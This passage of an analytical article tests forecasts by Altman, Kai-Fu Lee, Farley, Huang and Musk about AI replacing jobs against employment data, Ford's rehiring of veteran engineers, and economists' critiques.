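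### What Altman revised in May 2026

On 26 May 2026 Altman spoke by video to Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). Axios described this as an admission that he had been wrong to project the loss of entire categories of jobs.

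The quotation doesn't support such a broad reading. Altman was talking about how much had happened by a certain date, and he said of the risk that "it still may" materialize. He was also talking about entry-level white-collar jobs, which exist in many occupations, whereas his July 2025 forecast covered customer support at every level. The two groups overlap, since many support jobs are entry-level office jobs, but Altman didn't withdraw the forecast about support in the reported remarks.

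Altman did become more optimistic about employment overall. He said he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse" of the kind some AI companies talk about, because people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, then gone back to writing some of the replies himself. He can believe this and still expect AI to replace support agents, who deal with people all day, because he had already said in 2025 that he didn't mind an AI on a support line.

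Altman also explained why he had spoken so early. Critics had told him he could have spared the world a lot of fear, but he said he had seen a real risk that people should discuss. In Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he says he prefers too much transparency and "occasionally being wrong". He rated OpenAI's predictions as roughly right about technology and "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects. By that measure, his judgment of what a support AI can do deserves more trust than his judgment of how companies, customers and demand will respond.

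In October 2026, in an interview with Stanford's business school, Altman again sounded more like he had in 2025. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that he said AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though the change would come more slowly than many expect. The forecast covers far more than customer support, and he again gave no deadline.

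### OpenAI's interests at each date

OpenAI stood to gain from both the alarming and the reassuring statements. Speaking to bankers in July 2025, Altman named Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York as major OpenAI partners. He also said that other companies use OpenAI's technology to build tools that automate work such as customer support, so praise for support bots was indirectly praise for his own product. At the time, OpenAI was expanding its presence in Washington and planned to open an office there.

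OpenAI had the same interest in automation when Altman spoke to Carlson that September. In Berlin later that month, he promoted a new cloud service for the German public sector, which OpenAI had just announced with SAP and Microsoft. He called Germany the company's biggest market in Europe.

By May 2026 OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a stock market listing, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Reuters had earlier reported a possible valuation of $1 trillion. A forecast of mass job losses at that point might have attracted unwelcome political attention, but it might also have persuaded investors that the market for AI was enormous. At Stanford in October, Altman encouraged students to start companies and said many could be built on OpenAI's technology, which would make their founders OpenAI's customers.

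## Forecasts about the whole labour market: Lee, Farley and Musk

Altman's forecast about support agents covers roughly one American job in 65, while Lee, Farley and Musk made forecasts about whole labour markets. A job lost at one firm can reappear at another, so no single employer's records can show whether these broader forecasts are right.

### How Lee's "could" became "will"

CBS publicized its interview with Lee before the broadcast of 13 January 2019. A local station, WDEF, carried the text as *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world’s jobs*. The text opened with the claim that machines could do 40% of the world's jobs in as little as 15 years, and it included Lee's correction of "displaced" to "displaceable". But both the headline and the full title of the network's own clip, CBS News' *Venture capitalist*, used "will displace".

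In the preview, Lee also gives drivers 15 to 25 years, but in the broadcast transcript he gives them 15 to 20. The preview's longer range moves the end of his forecast for drivers from 2039 to 2044.

The two verbs need different tests. To check "could", somebody would go through a list of occupations in 2034 and judge whether a machine can do all the work in each to an acceptable standard, without needing employment figures. *More than programming?* (2023) describes an Oxford study by Frey and Osborne that made a similar assessment as a forecast. The researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a program then classified the other 632. They estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk within about two decades. Although "could" is the easier question, the answer still depends a good deal on who labels the occupations. When a critic asked 300 experts in AI and robotics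 to label the same 70, their answers put about 20% fewer jobs at risk.

Checking whether AI will replace workers, rather than whether it can, requires counting the people who lost work or never got it, and estimating how many would have had jobs without AI. A robot waiter that could do the job but cost ten times a waiter's wage would displace nobody. Companies can also replace workers with AI that does the job less well. Klarna, for example, handed conversations to chatbots that its own chief executive thought gave worse service.

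### The two estimates in Lee's book

Lee had distinguished between the two quantities in his book *AI Superpowers*, published a few months before the interview. Mal Warwick on Books quotes him as estimating that within ten to twenty years "we will be technically capable of automating 40 to 50 percent" of US jobs. McGregor (2018), in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, guessed that reviewers would seize on this number and asked them to notice the word "technical". Strategic Finance overlooked that qualification and compared the 40–50% with the highest unemployment ever recorded in the United States.

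Lee's estimate of unemployment was about half as large, at 20 to 25%, according to the economist Robert Atkinson's review of *AI Superpowers*. AI and Faith's *AI Superpowers* likewise says that Lee didn't expect actual losses to match the automatable share. The difference allows for employers who don't automate and workers who find other work. Unemployment of 25% would still be about as high as in the Great Depression.

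Atkinson thought both numbers far too high. Most serious studies, he wrote, put the automatable share at 10–25% and the resulting unemployment below 8%. He also accused Lee of assuming that a job lost to automation is gone for good. Companies automate to save money, he argued, and the savings go into lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money, and other companies hire workers to meet the demand. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, McAfee, a former chief economist of Microsoft, saw no apparent end to the things people want done, and thought it mattered more whether AI would raise or lower the skill that work requires. Operating a bulldozer takes more skill than using a shovel, while running a cotton gin takes less skill than the work it replaced.

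In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said he would agree with the argument about new jobs "if we had enough time", but that earlier revolutions took a century or longer and this one would take a generation. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. American farming gives some idea of what an economy can absorb. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) reports that agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 40% in 1900 to 20% in 1940 and 4% in 1970. The first halving took 40 years, the last ten of them during the Depression, while Lee was describing a change on a similar scale in 15 years.

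Lee was less definite about the 15-year timeline than the television interview suggests. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was "debatable" whether the jobs would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years, though he thought it inevitable that they would. He was predicting that jobs would disappear, so he didn't always limit his forecast to what AI would be "technically capable" of doing.

### Lee's earlier forecast, due in 2027

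Lee had made a bolder forecast in 2017. He told CNBC that AI would probably replace half of human jobs, according to KFI AM 640's *The Machines Will Take Nearly 50% Our Jobs Over Next Ten Years* (2017), dated 1 May. That July, Xing's *Shaping a smart world* (2017) described a Chinese book in which Lee and a co-author identified that half as jobs requiring "less than five seconds of thinking". On 13 November, Lee again told CNBC that half of jobs would go within a decade, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*. He expected white-collar jobs to go first because software alone could do them, while much manual work needed hand-eye coordination that machines lacked.

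In 2017 Lee forecast that AI would replace half of jobs in ten years. By January 2019 he was more cautious, saying only that it could replace 40% in 15 years. But when an interviewer asked him in March 2024 whether the older forecast still held, he called it "uncannily accurate", as Ma (2024) reports in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. His reason was that people who had once found him too aggressive had changed their minds after generative AI appeared, which is evidence about opinion and not about how many jobs had gone.

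The ten years end between May and November 2027. Taken literally, the 2017 forecast will almost certainly fail, because it would require the loss of well over a billion jobs in less than a year. It looks much better as a claim about what AI can do. In 2018 Lee was reasoning about narrow systems that take over repetitive work, and he didn't expect machines that think like people within 30 years, if ever. Today's models write, program and carry out research tasks, much of which goes well beyond repetitive work. He may turn out to have underestimated how much work machines could do, while expecting employers to adopt them too quickly.

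Lee also seems to have been right in 2017 about the order in which AI would displace jobs. The clearest signs of displacement so far are in call centres and offices, whereas the occupations he named on *60 Minutes* (drivers, chefs, waiters) involve physical work.

### Farley's half

At Aspen on 27 June 2025, Farley talked to the author Walter Isaacson about the shortage of skilled manual workers in what he calls the "essential economy", meaning everything that people move, build or fix. According to Mathews (2025), in *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*, he showed a picture of his grandfather, an hourly worker who was Ford's 389th hire. He estimated that factories were short of 600,000 workers and construction of nearly half a million, and complained that American education is built around the four-year degree.

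Farley said AI would replace "literally half" of US white-collar workers as a reason not to send every child to college. In the longer quotation in The Autopian, he went straight on to work he thought was safe, such as putting up power lines and laying water systems. He then asked for faster permits, more spending on vocational training and a national service programme for the trades.

Farley gave no method or date for his forecast that AI would replace half of white-collar workers, but his argument didn't depend on them and would have worked equally well with a quarter. Just before making the forecast, he said that entry-level hiring at tech companies had fallen 50% since 2019. That can't be the basis for his claim, because it covers only new hires in one industry, and a company that halves its hiring can still grow if few enough people leave. A month earlier, Amodei had warned about half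 of *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Farley may have been repeating that number without its qualifier, although nothing he said confirms this. According to Fortune (2025), by September 2025 he was describing junior programming and clerical jobs as especially exposed, which is closer to Amodei's version.

Farley was much more careful about factories. He told Isaacson that robots could do perhaps 10% of Ford's operations and that humanoid robots might raise that to 20%, "but it's not going to be 80%". He gave the example of a worker at a German plant who used a bicycle tyre and a wooden slat to close a truck's stuck tailgate. His statement about office workers deserves less weight, because factories are the part of the economy he knows best and he gave no range, reason or example for office work.

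### The engineers Ford hired

In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ford had rehired 350 engineers because AI had fallen short. Some outlets treated this as a retreat from Farley's forecast. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on executives who had softened their warnings about jobs, presented the hiring as confirmation of that softening.

The story comes from a press call on 24 June with Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering. *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers as AI Falls Short*, a Drudge Retort post (sitzkrieg, 2026), includes part of Bloomberg's report on the call, published the next day. Poon said that AI is only as good as the information used to train it, and that Ford hadn't paid enough attention to its most experienced engineers. According to The Next Web (2026), he explained that these engineers had left before their knowledge got into the automated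 systems, which then amplified poor inputs instead of catching design flaws.

The Next Web says Ford "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" the 350, so the figure includes people who already worked there. Ford hired about 300 veterans in vehicle engineering over "the last few years", and they now run weekly design reviews, according to a company release quoted in Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, puts the period at three years. Much of the hiring therefore came before Farley's remark at Aspen and can't reflect a change of mind about that remark.

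Ford's experience is decent evidence that automated quality checks didn't work well without expert engineers. The company also topped J.D. Power's ranking of mainstream brands for initial quality for the first time in 16 years, which fits the idea that the veterans helped, though other changes may have contributed. But Ford's experience is very weak evidence against Farley's forecast that AI will replace half of America's office workers. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since its 2020 peak, about 15 times the number of veterans it hired (350). Those cuts don't confirm the forecast either, since carmakers cut office staff for many reasons. The veterans are also improving the AI tools, which may eventually reduce the number of engineers Ford needs.

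### How far white-collar employment has fallen

The national count of white-collar jobs is a better test of Farley's claim. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study the labour market, found that the US has 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

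How this compares with "half" depends on the definition of white-collar work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey counts roughly 70 million people in managerial and professional occupations and 17 million in office and administrative support. This broad definition includes nurses and teachers. A narrower one covers only the industries that consist mostly of office work (information, finance, and professional and business services), which employ about 35 million people.

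| Definition | Total jobs | Farley's half | Fall of 700,000, as a share of that half | Gap of 1.5 million, as a share of that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, by occupation | About 87 million | 43.5 million | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Narrow, by industry | About 35 million | 17.5 million | 4% | 8.6% |

On either definition, the country is a long way from the half that Farley forecast. White-collar employment has fallen by about 200,000 jobs a year since April 2023, and at that pace reaching half would take between 90 and 220 years. The pace could rise sharply, for the same reason as in call centres. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Farley, because he forecast the gross number of workers replaced, while the fall of 700,000 is net of any new white-collar jobs.

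AI's part in the decline is uncertain. Growth elsewhere rules out a general slump. The researchers trace the gap to employers hiring fewer people, as one would expect if companies were using AI to avoid filling vacancies, and they name AI as a possible cause. But the decline began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and could replace very few office workers. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen steeply, so the decline must have started mostly for reasons other than AI. AI may have become the main cause later.

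Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, according to Wallstreetcn. That is about 190,000 a year, close to the average white-collar decline, although the two figures cover different jobs and periods. The same article cites a study of nearly 22,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and Revelio Labs. Headcount grew by 10.2% at the firms that spent the most on AI, above $30 per employee a month. This counts against the view that heavy use of AI already leads to smaller staffs in general, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since a growing firm has more money to spend on software.

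*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In a much-quoted finding, over 90% said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. That is far below Farley's forecast of half, but it would be over a million jobs if it applied to the whole US workforce. The executives answered before most of the 2026 models were released. Their answers may also miss part of the effect that Burning Glass describes, because executives can easily overlook vacancies that nobody asked to open.

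### Huang's argument about tasks and purposes

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that people who forecast mass job losses confuse the tasks in a job with its purpose. His usual example is the radiologist. Reading scans is a task, and AI has become very good at it, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. Hospitals that read scans faster can treat more patients, so they keep hiring radiologists.

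The argument is sound, but only if demand grows enough to use up the time saved. The record is mixed. Among four American occupations changed by technology, the number of typists fell about fiftyfold over 50 years and the number of telephone operators about 300-fold, while the number of lawyers increased fourfold and the number of programmers elevenfold, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*.

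Typists are a particular problem for Huang's argument because the purpose of their work outlasted their occupation. The world produces far more typed text than it did in 1970, but office workers began to type it themselves. Radiology might go the same way if patients or family doctors could get a reliable diagnosis directly from an AI. Unlike Huang, Altman based his more hopeful view of May 2026 on people's wish to deal with other people.

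Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in the public not fearing AI. The data on typists and programmers are a better guide than his motives. They suggest considering, for each occupation, how much more of its output people would buy if it were cheaper.

### Musk and the end of the need to work

Musk made a different kind of forecast, that work would become optional. On 19 November 2025 he guessed this would take 10 to 20 years, and on 30 November he said on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that it would take "less than 20 years". Both forecasts have an outer limit of November 2045.

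Statisticians count people as unemployed if they are looking for work and can't find it. In Musk's future nobody would have to look for work, so the unemployment rate could be close to zero even if hardly anyone had a job. Lee's forecast of 20 to 25% unemployment, by contrast, implies millions of people who still need wages and can't earn them.

For the claim to come true, at least three things have to happen:

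1. Robots become capable of nearly all the physical work that people depend on, including repairs, care and farming.
2. Manufacturers build them in enormous numbers, at a price that makes human labour pointless.
3. People without wages receive enough income, or enough free goods, to live well.

The first two are engineering problems, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune she doubted the timetable for solving them. AI software has become cheap quickly, she said, but robots remain expensive and specialized. People have been building machines since the Industrial Revolution, and progress in such an old field tends to get harder. One reply is that AI may now speed up robot design too, and past experience can't rule that out. But Farley's estimate supports Marinescu's objection. If humanoids could do only 20% of the work in a place as orderly as a car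 factory, homes and building sites will take longer.

By a rough calculation, the world would need nearly 600 million robots to replace its physical workers, if half of its 3.5 billion or so workers do physical jobs and one robot working around the clock replaces three of them. Building that many in ten years would mean making about 60 million a year. Carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year, so the number isn't absurd. But manufacturers built humanoids in the low tens of thousands at most in 2025. The late end of Musk's range is more plausible than the early end, which would require them to reach car-industry volumes almost at once.

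The third condition is political, and better robots won't satisfy it. Whoever owns the machines will receive the income from them unless governments tax it or spread the ownership. Musk has spoken of a "universal high income" without explaining who would pay it. He has also suggested that money will become irrelevant, but people would still need some way to decide who gets land and other scarce things.

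Lee doubts that government payments would make up for lost jobs. He told IEEE Spectrum that many recipients would become depressed, because work gives their lives meaning. He wants governments to pay people for care work, community service and education. Musk expects people to treat work as a hobby.

Musk has more to gain from this forecast than any of the other five men have from theirs, because Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid robot and would be worth a great deal if robots did all the work. On 6 November 2025, less than two weeks before the forum, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion. One of the plan's targets is delivering a million robots.

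Musk hasn't moved the dates much since. On Peter Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because it wouldn't matter. In July, Wallstreetcn listed him among the executives who had changed their message, but its evidence was his remark that work will be like a hobby, which he had already made in November 2025. The retirement advice is riskier than the forecast itself, because people who follow it will be poor in old age if the forecast is wrong, whereas those who save anyway will at worst have money they didn't need.
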